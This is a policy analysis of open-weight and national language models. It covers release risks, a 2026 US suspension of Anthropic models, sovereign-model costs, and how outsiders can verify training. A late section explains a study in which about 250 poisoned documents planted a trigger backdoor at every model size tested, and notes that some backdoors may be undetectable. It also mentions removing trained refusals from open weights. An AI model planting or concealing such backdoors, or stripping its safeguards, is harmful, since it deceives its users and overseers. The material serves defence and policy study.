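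As the Apertus developers argue, removing dangerous material from the training data is a more durable safeguard than trained refusals. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole areas of science can greatly reduce what a model knows about biological threats. One such filter used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. But other researchers found filtering ineffective when they tested it on gpt-oss. Filtering also has little effect on general tendencies such as toxicity. An institute has to decide whether to filter before training begins, so a release standard introduced after the model is finished can't affect that decision.

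Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish weights, and they note that the security institutes have different priorities. Singapore's, for instance, pays more attention to particular applications than to frontier models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article for the AI publication Transformer, CFG's researchers accept that a framework will take time and that adapting the medical-database model to AI needs careful design. One difficulty is that a single leak from a vetted researcher would make a restricted release permanently public.

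Even effective limits would also have drawbacks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models might never qualify for open release, which would leave most of the world without them. Opponents fear that restrictions would mainly concentrate power in the largest AI companies.

### Meta and Muse Spark

A company can judge a model acceptable as a service but unsuitable for open release, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years, and many governments built on them. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Pablo Chavez found Llama in 14 of the 36 cases in which a national project had disclosed a base model, including projects in Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and Chile. But when Meta released Muse Spark through its own assistant in 2026, it kept the weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as saying that the model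 "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing".

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, helps explain the case for limits on release. Before adding safeguards, Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone produce chemical or biological weapons, and rated it "high risk". Meta then added refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over long periods. With these in place, it lowered the rating to "moderate or lower".

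The lower rating would not apply to an open release. Meta can monitor users only while they use its service, and anyone with the weights could remove the trained refusals. Meta also left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment because it assumed users would not have the weights. The rating from before the safeguards is therefore the better guide to the risk of releasing the weights.

The same report also contains evidence against limits on release. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the hardest steps in carrying out an attack. The best open model scored 53 to Muse Spark's 67 on chemical threats and 56 to its 50 on biological threats, and both scored 92 on carrying out a plan. If those scores are a fair guide, withholding Muse Spark did little to prevent misuse, because a determined person could already download a model with similar abilities.

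### Which models the argument covers

The claims about recall and repair apply to every developer, however small the model. Even the careful Apertus developers could apply only the crawler blocks that existed in January 2025. A block that a website owner added later can affect future training, but it can't remove the text from weights that people have already downloaded. If someone finds that a model recites a private person's address, the institute can publish a corrected version but can't withdraw the old one. Some serious harms also require far less than a frontier model. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

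The argument about weapons and major cyberattacks depends much more on capability. Removing a model's refusals matters only if the model can then provide dangerous help that is hard to get elsewhere. Prelude 9B has no trained refusals, so its risk depends entirely on what it knows and can do. The national models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier. Özcan and colleagues say that many existing open models may count as low-risk under a credible standard and would not have to be withdrawn. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar view in 2024. The agency found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open models and act as they improved.

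Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but say this does not prove that the models are safe. Without systematic testing, people might learn that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold only after its release. This is a good reason for a national institute to test its model for dangerous abilities before release, but a weak reason to withhold a model that passes.

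### If equal models are already public

Supporters of open release reply that withholding one institute's model does not prevent misuse if anyone can download an equally capable one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a strong example. Lawfare reported in July 2026 that it ranked second on one independent index and third on another, and that Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July. Someone looking for help with an attack would have little reason to choose Apertus instead. If the Swiss universities withheld Apertus, they would mostly deprive the hospitals, newsrooms and researchers who want an open model.

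This reply uses the concept of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with available models and information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations, discusses open-weight models in these terms. The report recognises their value for research, but notes that nobody can recall them and that their safeguards are easier to remove. It also warns that small marginal increases in risk can add up to a substantial overall risk.

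The counter-reply, based on that warning, is that the argument excuses every release but the first. Each developer compares its model with those already public, so each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each increase some risk by 5 percent, no single developer has added much, but the risk has grown by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Developers who set their own limits can also reach opposite decisions about similar models. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as a possible aid to weapons development, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general tests. Those tests did not measure the dangers that concerned Anthropic, so the two models may not have been equally risky.

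The argument for delaying release is strongest when an open model would be the first at a new level of capability, because the delay gives others time to prepare. *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best open models trail the closed frontier by about six months, and argues that this leaves time to warn people and plan a defence. It nevertheless considers an immediate ban not worth the effort. National institutes' models have so far been well behind the best open models, so delaying their release would give others almost no extra time.

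A common rule could achieve more than one institute's restraint if governments could enforce it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects the claim that bad actors would get the weights anyway. Most people download models from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban could reach all these companies. It would have less effect on copies already in circulation. CFG notes that these spread through mirror sites and file-sharing networks, so a ban would have to take effect before the weights were public.

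## The case for a country having its own model

Some governments back open models because they want AI that no foreign company or government can switch off, reprice or alter. This motive has little to do with inspecting models or preventing misuse. Open weights serve it because weights stored on a domestic server stay there, but these governments would accept a closed model that did the same job. Zingg and colleagues count South Korea's fully closed HyperCLOVA X THINK among the models built for sovereignty. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, treats openness as a possible disadvantage, because a country that publishes its training data gives away what made its model distinctive.

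### Control and capacity

Zingg and colleagues define digital sovereignty as a nation's ability to control the digital infrastructure it depends on and to set its own rules for it. For language models, they divide it into control and capacity. Control covers who may use, run, inspect and regulate the systems a country already has. Capacity is the ability to develop the next system, or to obtain it from others without falling into a one-sided dependency.

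Open weights give a country most of the control it could want. It can run the model for as long as it has suitable hardware, and it can change the model's behaviour. Any company may host the weights, so the country can choose among hosts that compete on price. Engineers can correct an outdated fact in the model in minutes with lightweight editing methods.

Open weights do much less for capacity. A downloaded model stays the same while newer models improve, and its initial training limits how far fine-tuning can raise its abilities. Published data and training code help somewhat more, because another country can start from them, but they don't supply chips, data centres, electricity or engineers. Zingg and colleagues write that getting a model is often the easiest part, and they think most of the difficulty lies in securing these other resources.

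The canton of Ticino controls the model it uses to translate confidential documents, which is its own fine-tuned copy of Apertus. If the Swiss universities ended the project, the canton could keep using its copy but could not train a successor. It depends on institutions in Lausanne, Zurich and Lugano for that, which it presumably prefers to depending on companies in California.

Portugal's government had similar aims for Amália, which it meant for others to build on. The €5.5 million project also gave a Portuguese team practice in building a model. But the budget came from the EU's temporary recovery fund, so Portugal will have to find other money for the next version.

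### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was the more powerful, and only a short list of countries, companies and organisations could use it. Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, had gone on general release a few days before.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order in a letter placing both models under export controls. The controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to foreigners inside it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), they also covered the company's own foreign employees. Techzine explained that Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone,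 Americans included. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. After reviewing a demonstration, the company said the technique had found only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It complied but objected that the government had not followed a transparent legal process.

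The restrictions lasted 19 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "select government organizations", according to *Fable's return and fallout*. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, instead describes the recipients as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

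Rennolds (2026) reported alarm among European politicians by the following day. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) called the shutdown the first time that Washington had effectively used a "kill switch" on foreign users of American AI. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Fortune that Europe's dependence was something "we have always known, but never really felt". The European Commission, which had published a package of measures on technological sovereignty nine days earlier, took the order as further evidence that Europe needed them. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note dated 15 June, warned against playing the event down.

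Canada had particular reason to worry. Anthropic had given it access to Mythos earlier that month, according to BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*, so Canada had had access for at most two weeks when the order came. G7 leaders then discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models, the Grenada Chronicle reported, but they disclosed few details.

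The legal scholar Théodore Christakis disputed the talk of a kill switch in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that nobody should read the order as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. The facts support him, since Americans lost access too and the stated concern was a security flaw. But a hospital or ministry that loses a service has the same problem whether or not anyone meant to harm it, so government lawyers who draft continuity plans have to consider what a supplier's government can do as well as what it intends.

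It is harder to say how much a national model would have helped. Offices could have moved routine translation from Fable 5 to Apertus, but not difficult programming, because the national models are far behind the frontier. For programming, they would have done better with another American model, and several remained on sale. The episode therefore supports having a second supplier at least as strongly as it supports building a model. A second supplier is an imperfect safeguard, though, because the closest substitutes came from companies under the same government, which in the same month had OpenAI limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

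An open-weight model from any country would also have kept running if an office had already downloaded it. Continuity is therefore a reason to keep a copy of a good open model, but a government needs further reasons to pay for developing its own.

### What a downloaded copy does not provide

One reason for a country to have its own model is that a foreign developer may stop publishing its models' weights, as Meta did when it withheld those of Muse Spark. The country would keep its copy of the old model but have no newer one to build on. If it had trained models before, it would at least know how to train another.

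Lu and colleagues describe this skill as cumulative. Teams acquire it through practice, including failed runs, and it depends on data pipelines and partnerships that take years to set up. A country that waits builds up what they call capability debt, and may find it harder to catch up even as computing gets cheaper. Singapore started SEA-LION in late 2022 mainly to learn how to train language models, and secondarily out of concern about sending sensitive data to foreign services.

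Another reason is that developers make political choices on their users' behalf. During the 2024 US election campaign, for example, OpenAI restricted how its models handled political content and gave prominence to sources it considered authoritative. Lu and colleagues argue that a government relying on such a provider may give up its say over how the system treats national history or identity. Taiwan developed its TAIDE model partly as a counterweight to Chinese models, which have to reflect "core socialist" values, according to *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a 2026 report by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS).

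A government can change some of this by fine-tuning a foreign model, though it will know little about the training it is trying to correct. Language coverage can be a bigger obstacle. When the SEA-LION team looked for open models to build on, many had been trained on too little Khmer, Burmese and Lao. Tests of national models on their own cultures give mixed results, so a domestic model is not necessarily better.

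Tanner and colleagues also warn that domestic control can itself be dangerous. A government that decides how a model discusses politics can use it for censorship and defend this as sovereignty. Publishing the weights and training data gives citizens some protection, because they can examine the government's model and run an altered version of it. Supporters of national control therefore have their own reason to want full release.

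### The sceptics' case

The sceptics accept most of these aims but doubt that building a model is a sensible way to reach them. Two of their main texts appeared in February 2026, and both come from groups with a stake in the question. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give money to Brookings and CEPS, which say that donations don't influence their findings. Several of the people who wrote *Buy versus Build an LLM* led or co-led SEA-LION and Apertus. Their cautions carry extra weight because they are advising most governments against the most ambitious version of what they did themselves.

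Lu and colleagues' first concern is cost. A published figure for training a model usually covers only the final run, and leaves out the earlier tests of designs and settings. They cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that total computing for development is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Hardware also fails. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model. Lu and colleagues suggest that governments estimate the budget for a model built from scratch by looking at the market value of companies that have built a comparable one. That surely overstates the cost for a public institute, since investors also pay for expected profits, but it gives an idea of what it takes to assemble such a team.

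A modest project does not guarantee a useful result. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a chatbot to answer legal questions and shut it down after it gave unreliable advice.

The second concern is that a national model will become outdated. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly replace or retire a model within months to about a year. Government staff and citizens get used to the newer versions and will gradually stop using a national model that falls behind. Lu and colleagues point out that these three companies already hold 88 percent of the market for supplying models to businesses through online interfaces. A government that pays for one model and no successor may soon own a system that few people want to use, which Tanner and colleagues call stranded investment.

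Staff are the third difficulty. Few engineers have trained a large model, and technology companies pay them far more than a ministry can. Losing one lead designer can set back an advanced project by months or years. Lu and colleagues add that a government can buy processors but not the software needed to train the largest models efficiently on thousands of them. Good training software can double a team's efficiency, and few people know how to write it.

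Singapore's SEA-LION project began with two small models trained from scratch, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The team trained its own models partly because the licence of Meta's first Llama model ruled out commercial use. Once better open models with looser licences appeared, the team switched to adapting those, first at 8 billion parameters and then at 70 billion. It reduced the fourth version to 27 billion because users in the region found large models too expensive to run.

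A national model still needs foreign chips. Switzerland trained Apertus on the Alps supercomputer, which has about 11,000 Nvidia GH200 processors. According to Tanner and colleagues, American companies lead the design of such chips, Taiwan makes the most advanced ones, South Korea supplies memory, and the Netherlands and Japan supply manufacturing equipment. The EU uses about 20 percent of the world's microchips and makes 9 percent, mostly older types. The United States already controls exports of advanced chips, so it could hold back another country's AI by blocking the chips for its next supercomputer instead of cutting off access to a chatbot.

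Chips already installed would keep working, so a country with a machine like Alps would lose capacity slowly. The risk of losing access also depends on who operates the machine. In its partnership with Microsoft, the Emirati company G42 owns the physical infrastructure, but Microsoft runs it and provides the cloud services. A model on such a system is safer from withdrawal than one on a server in Virginia, but less safe than one on a machine the country runs itself, as Switzerland does with Alps.

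Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can achieve sovereignty at every level, from minerals to applications. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which governments would map their dependencies, buy from several suppliers and insist on systems they can move between suppliers. Most countries would put their effort into applications, where local knowledge matters more and costs are lower. Supporters of national control can agree that total independence is impossible and still want enough of it to get through a 19-day cut-off. The two sides differ over whether contracts would have provided that. Tanner and colleagues recommend contractual safeguards with cloud providers, but concede that these have limits under geopolitical stress.

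European researchers disagreed about how to respond to the cut-off. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that some called for massive joint investment in European AI, while others argued that Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

### Build, adapt or buy on $6 million

Suppose a country has $6 million to spend over three years, roughly what Amália cost, and wants to translate and summarise confidential documents in its own language. It has no supercomputer and must rent processors. Lu and colleagues report the cost and processor hours of training DeepSeek V3, from China, and Olmo 3.1, a recent fully open model from Ai2. Both work out at about $2 per processor hour. The table applies that price to models of different sizes. The last column adds Epoch AI's range for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that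 range for the most advanced models, so it may not fit smaller projects well.

| Option | Example | Final training run | With experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train 70B from scratch | Apertus 1.0 | $12 million | $14–48 million |
| Train 32B from scratch | Olmo 3.1 | $2.75 million | $3.3–11 million |
| Train 8.6B from scratch | LLM-jp-4 | $1.4 million | $1.7–5.6 million |
| Adapt a 70B open-weight model | SEA-LION v3 | $0.15 million | $0.2–0.6 million |
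| Buy access | – | None | None |

The Apertus row uses the 6 million processor hours that Lu and colleagues report. The Swiss team estimates that repeating the run over 90 days would take 8.8 million hours and cost nearly $18 million. Nobody has published a cost for LLM-jp-4, so that row is an inference from the usual formula for training compute, which gives about half as much computing as Olmo 3.1.

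For SEA-LION v3, the team trained an existing 70-billion-parameter model on another 200 billion tokens, using 76,160 processor hours. Lu and colleagues list only 1,350 processor hours for a 9-billion-parameter version. That can't be right if this model was also trained on 200 billion tokens, because the processors would have had to run at more than twice their maximum speed. The figure is probably the number of hours the run took on eight processors, which would make the total 10,800 processor hours, or about $22,000, and would match the efficiency of the larger run.

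Every option except buying also needs hardware to run the finished model. At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes, which fits comfortably on a server with eight processors. At the same $2 an hour per processor, the server costs about $140,000 a year, or $420,000 over the three years. A heavily used service would need several servers.

This budget is too small to train a model the size of Apertus. The country could afford a model with 8.6 billion parameters, but after paying for the server it would have at most $3.9 million, and possibly nothing, left for staff, data and testing. It could not afford a second version. The model would probably translate worse than an adapted model eight times its size, and its main value would be the experience the team gained.

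Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model suits the need much better. Even if the country adapted a new base model every year and each attempt cost the full $0.6 million, it would have about $3.8 million left after paying for the server. It would need most of that for people and data. Singapore's government put about $52 million into SEA-LION, according to Tanner and colleagues, more than 300 times the computing cost of the 70-billion-parameter version. The SEA-LION team had to interview people in the field to collect material on subjects such as rural farming, and copyright lawsuits elsewhere had raised the prices owners asked for their texts.

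Buying access is the quickest option and could well be the cheapest. Public contracts are a poor guide to the price because it depends so much on the service. Lu and colleagues cite one contract with the Australian government for $50,000 and one with the Pentagon for $200 million. For this country, any offer well below $2 million a year would save money. The obstacle is that an ordinary online service would process the confidential documents on the provider's computers. Some companies will install a model in a government-approved cloud, which protects the documents better, but the buyer may still depend on the company for updates and continued permission to use the model.

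On these figures, the country should adapt an open-weight model for confidential work and buy a commercial service for the rest. Neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires its offices to use the national model for everything, and both use commercial models for much of their less sensitive work. The answer would change for a country that already owned a large public supercomputer, as Switzerland did when it decided to train Apertus, or whose language was missing from every open model. It would also change if good new base models stopped appearing. Lu and colleagues suggest guarding against that with small early investments, such as a trial training run or a set of tests in the national language. The $3.8 million could cover a modest trial, but that would leave less money for the translators and engineers who make the adapted model useful.

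## Can outsiders check what is in a fully open model?

Supporters of full release say that it lets people check a model instead of taking the developer's word. EPFL promised "full reproducibility of the training process" when it announced Apertus. Liu and colleagues say they chose the data, software and outside models for LLM-jp-4 so that others could verify and reproduce the work. But Zingg and colleagues argue that nobody outside a project can confirm in practice that the published weights came from the published data and code, so users of a fully open model still depend heavily on the developer's honesty.

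All four critics work at ETH Zurich, which helped build Apertus, so they have little to gain from playing down what it achieved. The technical report from EPFL and its partners lists one of them, Florian Tramèr, among the project's advisers.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "reproducible". A team with enough computing power can follow the Swiss training recipe for Apertus and expect a model of about the same quality. Verifying Apertus itself is more demanding, because the team would have to show that the file people download came from that recipe and that nobody added anything along the way.

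### Rebuilding a program and retraining a model

Programmers write software as source code, which a compiler turns into the file that users run. Some programs have reproducible builds, meaning that anyone can repeat this step under controlled conditions and compare the result with the official file bit by bit. If the two files match, the official one came from the published source, which reviewers can read. Reviewers miss bugs, and a tampered compiler could add code, but a rebuild takes few resources.

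Retraining a large model takes months and would almost certainly produce different weights, even if the auditor did everything right, because computers round numbers to a limited precision after nearly every operation. The order in which numbers are added can therefore change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

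Software can make a training run repeatable on one machine, but a different kind of machine will still give slightly different results. One reason is that training consists largely of very long sums, which different processors split differently among thousands of parallel units. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes. For example, some chips treat numbers very close to zero as zero, and two chips given the same seed can draw different random numbers. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so the differences accumulate.

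The setup of a real training run also changes along the way. The Swiss team trained the larger Apertus model on 2,048 processors at some times and 4,096 at others. It changed the data mixture four times, and at three of those changes it also changed the seed that shuffles the documents. Partway through, it replaced the software environment to remove a bug that caused crashes. The documentation records these changes, but an auditor repeating the run would have to make each one at the right moment.

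LLM-jp-4 is even harder to verify in this sense, because the consortium trained it partly on texts it is not allowed to redistribute. Outsiders could confirm that the training recipe works by training a model on an equivalent collection, but that model's weights would differ from the published ones even if the hardware rounded every calculation identically.

Reading a model's weights cannot replace retraining it, because researchers cannot yet reliably trace a model's behaviour to particular weights. Software engineers can review a program they did not write because they can usually work out from a line of code what it makes the program do, but an auditor of a model mostly has to test for faults that someone has already thought of.

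### What it would cost to retrain Apertus

The Swiss team estimates that repeating the 70-billion-parameter run would take 8.8 million processor hours, including overheads. The figure for the original run is about 6 million hours, but EPFL and its partners call this an underestimate because it leaves out failures, downtime and the time spent loading weights. The launch announcement's figure of more than 10 million hours also covers research on other Swiss models.

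The table's cost estimates use a rate of about $2 per processor hour, based on Lu and colleagues' figures. For comparison, the table includes two models from Pythia, a set of small fully open models. *Pythia* (2023) reports their training times. They were trained on older processors, which probably cost less to rent.

| Run to repeat | Processor hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B, with overheads | 8.8 million | $18 million |
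| Apertus 1.0 70B, main run only | 6 million | $12 million |
| Further training of the 70B model for version 1.5 | 1.5 million | $3 million |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 72,300 | $145,000 |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 4,830 | $10,000 |
| 250 steps of Apertus 1.0 70B | 1,600 | $3,200 |

Xu and colleagues report the training hours for version 1.5, which started from the finished first version. An auditor who distrusted both versions would have to pay for both training runs.

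A university department could repeat a Pythia training run. To repeat the Apertus run, an auditor would need more than a third of the Alps supercomputer for three months, or the same capacity from a commercial provider. CSCS operates Alps and helped build Apertus, so an auditor who used Alps would need help from one of the developers. Retraining would produce a second model with different weights. Similar test scores would suggest that the developers had described their recipe honestly, but would not reveal a hidden behaviour added to the original.

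The last row of the table is more encouraging. The Swiss engineers saved the weights every 250 steps, so an auditor who had two consecutive sets of saved weights and the optimiser's internal records could repeat the training between them and check whether the result was close to the published weights. In the engineers' speed tests, each step processed 16.8 million tokens and each processor handled 723 tokens a second. At that rate, repeating 250 steps means processing 4.2 billion tokens, which takes about 1,600 processor hours.

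But a close match does not rule out cheating, because nobody can tell a small change in the data from ordinary rounding differences. The full run contains about 3,600 stretches of this length, and replaying all of them would take about as much computing as the original run.

### Proving how a model was trained

Several research groups have tried to make such checks more exact or do them with less computation. In proof-of-learning, the developer keeps a log of the training run, and a verifier recomputes some of the steps and accepts the log if the results are close enough to those recorded. Zingg and colleagues consider the method too fragile to rely on. Donaghy and colleagues add that it gives only a probability and could miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger), because planting one takes so little data.

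A zero-knowledge proof of training would be much stronger. The developer would prove mathematically that the weights came from running a stated procedure on a stated dataset, and others could check the proof without seeing the data. In principle, this would also work for closed models. Zingg and colleagues say that producing such a proof is too expensive to be practical.

Verifiable training addresses the rounding problem by making every machine round in the same way. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved exact replication across three types of Nvidia processor, with models of up to 117 million parameters. They computed at a higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results, and passed the trainer's rounding decisions to the auditor.

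OPEN-1B, which Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn released in September 2026, has about 1.6 billion parameters, or 1.1 billion without the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Gensyn's software performs every addition in a fixed order on every supported chip, including ordinary processors and Apple laptops. It computes each random number from the seed and a position, so it does not depend on the machine. The training text stays in the same order however many processors run the training.

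After each step, the software computes a hash of the model's state, a short string of characters that changes if even one bit of the state changes. An auditor can replay a step on one machine, running the cluster's parallel calculations one after another, and compare the hashes. If they match, the step happened as published.

A data-centre processor would need about 15 minutes to replay one step, judging by the run's speed on a single eight-processor machine. The run had roughly 85,000 steps, so replaying all of them would take more than 20,000 processor hours. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. Sampling alone would be weak protection against a small change, because auditors who checked a random 1 percent of the steps would have a 1 percent chance of finding a single altered step.

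The main drawback of the method is that it slows training. On 48 processors, Gensyn's software ran about five times slower than standard training software, and nearly seven times slower when it also computed the hashes. Gensyn could train OPEN-1B on only 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what Ai2 used for its OLMo 2 model of similar size, and OPEN-1B scores worse than that model on tests. Training Apertus on 4,096 processors would have taken about 15 months instead of 90 days at the same five-fold slowdown.

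Gensyn also has an interest in persuading people that ordinary open models fall short. It describes its library of exact operations as proprietary, so auditors would depend on the company for the library unless they could inspect it or write their own. Still, OPEN-1B shows that exact checks are possible for a small but useful language model. Srivastava and colleagues' experiments two years earlier had not shown this.

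Attested training uses hardware to let users check a model without retraining it. The developer runs the training inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't alter. When the run starts, the chip computes a hash of the training code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The code then records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. Users can compare this signed report with the published files.

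Researchers have so far done this only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because of hardware limits. Zingg and colleagues think these limits may soon disappear, since Nvidia has begun to build sealed environments into its AI processors. Users would still have to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody breaks into the sealed environment. Having Nvidia vouch for a model would also be awkward for a country that trained it to reduce its dependence on American companies. The method still strengthens the case for full release, because the public can compare the hashes only if they have the data, the code and the weights.

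Zingg and colleagues suggest a more modest safeguard that an institute could adopt for its next run. The developer would publish a hash of its dataset before training, then let a public source of random numbers determine which documents the model is trained on, and in what order. This would make it harder to tailor the data, although outsiders would still have to trust the developer to train on the selected documents.

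### A few hundred documents in trillions of tokens

Even a perfect proof of training would show only that the weights came from the published data. Someone might have planted harmful text in that data, and a developer who collects billions of web pages could include it without knowing.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much tampered text it takes to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. They deliberately planted a mild behaviour, making the models produce gibberish when a trigger appeared in the text.

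One hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. These results suggest that large models are easier targets, because developers gather more text from more places while the attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents.

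It is uncertain how far this applies to a national model. Apertus has five times as many parameters as the largest model in the study and was trained on nearly 60 times as much text. Backdoors that trigger more complicated behaviour may also require more documents. The study did not test whether its backdoors survive post-training, but in a smaller experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened one backdoor.

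If the number did hold at that scale, the poisoned text would make up about one token in 36 million of Apertus's training data. The difficulty of finding it depends mostly on false alarms. FineWeb, the web collection that LLM-jp graded for educational value, contains 24.5 billion documents. Suppose 250 of them are poisoned and an auditor's scanner catches every one. If the scanner also wrongly flags one harmless document in a million, it will raise about 24,500 false alarms, which a small team could read through. At one in a thousand, there would be about 24.5 million, too many for anyone to read.

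The auditor would also have to know what to scan for. According to Zingg and colleagues, attackers can disguise poisoned text in sophisticated ways, and theorists have proved that someone could plant a backdoor that nobody can detect even with full access to the weights. Practical detectors that examine the finished model catch many known kinds of poisoning, but they often fail when the harmful behaviour has no specific trigger.

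Even finding a backdoor would not show who put it there. The developer could have planted it, but so could an employee acting alone, or a stranger whose forum post from years before ended up in the training data. A developer that did plant the backdoor could plausibly blame such a stranger.

Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first. Defenders can then examine the data and the model with whatever tools they have. Publishing the data lets anyone examine it, and a scanner invented in 2030 can still be run on a dataset from 2025. The Swiss team put a small set of artificial examples into Apertus's training data for research on poisoning, and published that set separately so that people who build scanners have known cases to look for.

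### What an auditor can check

An auditor of a closed model can only send it questions and study the answers. An auditor can do much more with a fully released model, and some of this with open weights alone.

| Check | Fully open | Weights only | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the developer's tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the provider may change the model |
| Confirm that a copy matches the official file | Yes | Yes | No |
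| Examine the model's internal calculations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search for personal or copyrighted text | Yes | Only by getting the model to recite it | Only by getting the model to recite it |
| Search for test questions in the training data | Yes | No | No |
| Read the filters and training code | Yes | No | No |
| Repeat part of the training | Yes, if the developer saved enough | No | No |

Comparing hashes is the easiest of these checks, and it shows definitively whether a copy matches the official file. If a criminal poisoned a copy of Apertus and offered it on a lookalike website, a user could detect the change by comparing the copy's hash with the official one. The check cannot reveal problems in the official file itself, and many people never do it.

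The data searches are probably the most useful to the public. A novelist can look for her book, and a website owner can see whether the developers respected a request to keep crawlers out. The Swiss team has published its filtering tools, so an outsider can run them again and look for pages they should have removed. An auditor can also search for material the filters weren't designed to catch, such as names and home addresses. These searches work best when the developer publishes the text itself. Some developers publish only a list of web addresses, and the pages can change or disappear before anyone checks them.

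The Swiss developers found leaked test questions in their own post-training examples. Such leaks matter to anyone who compares models by their scores, but a customer of a closed model cannot search its training data for them.

Published code lets a reviewer check whether the program that loads the training data favours certain documents, and whether the files that come with a model contain malicious instructions. Researchers have found such instructions in models on Hugging Face.

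In part of their study, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a checkpoint saved midway, which let them run many experiments without doing a full training run each time. They could do this because Pythia's developers had released the optimiser's records along with the weights and code. An auditor would use the same materials, although the team was not auditing Pythia.

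Apertus's own developers or colleagues at ETH Zurich made several of the existing checks on the model. The developers looked for leaked test questions and measured how much training text the model recites. Zingg and colleagues compared what various projects had published.

Outsiders can make some checks using only the technical report. At the reported speed of 723 tokens a second per processor, training on 15 trillion tokens should take 5.8 million processor hours, and the developers report about 6 million. At 560 watts per processor, a 90-day run should use 5 gigawatt-hours, which matches the reported figure. These matches don't prove that the figures are true, but false figures would have to be consistent with each other to pass the same checks.

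Outsiders can't fully check everything that went into an open model. Zingg and colleagues note that a model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's traits, and Apertus was trained on many answers generated by Qwen and Llama models. An auditor can read those answers but may not notice a bias that no single answer reveals.

A developer can also arrange an audit without releasing everything. Zingg and colleagues describe a closed developer that shows its data and code to a government auditor under a confidentiality agreement, perhaps with unannounced visits. This gives a regulator much of what full release would, but gives the novelist and the website owner no access. The regulator also still couldn't confirm that the weights were trained on the data it had inspected. Zingg and colleagues warn that official approval could then give people more confidence than the audit justified.

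### Whether partial checks deter dishonesty

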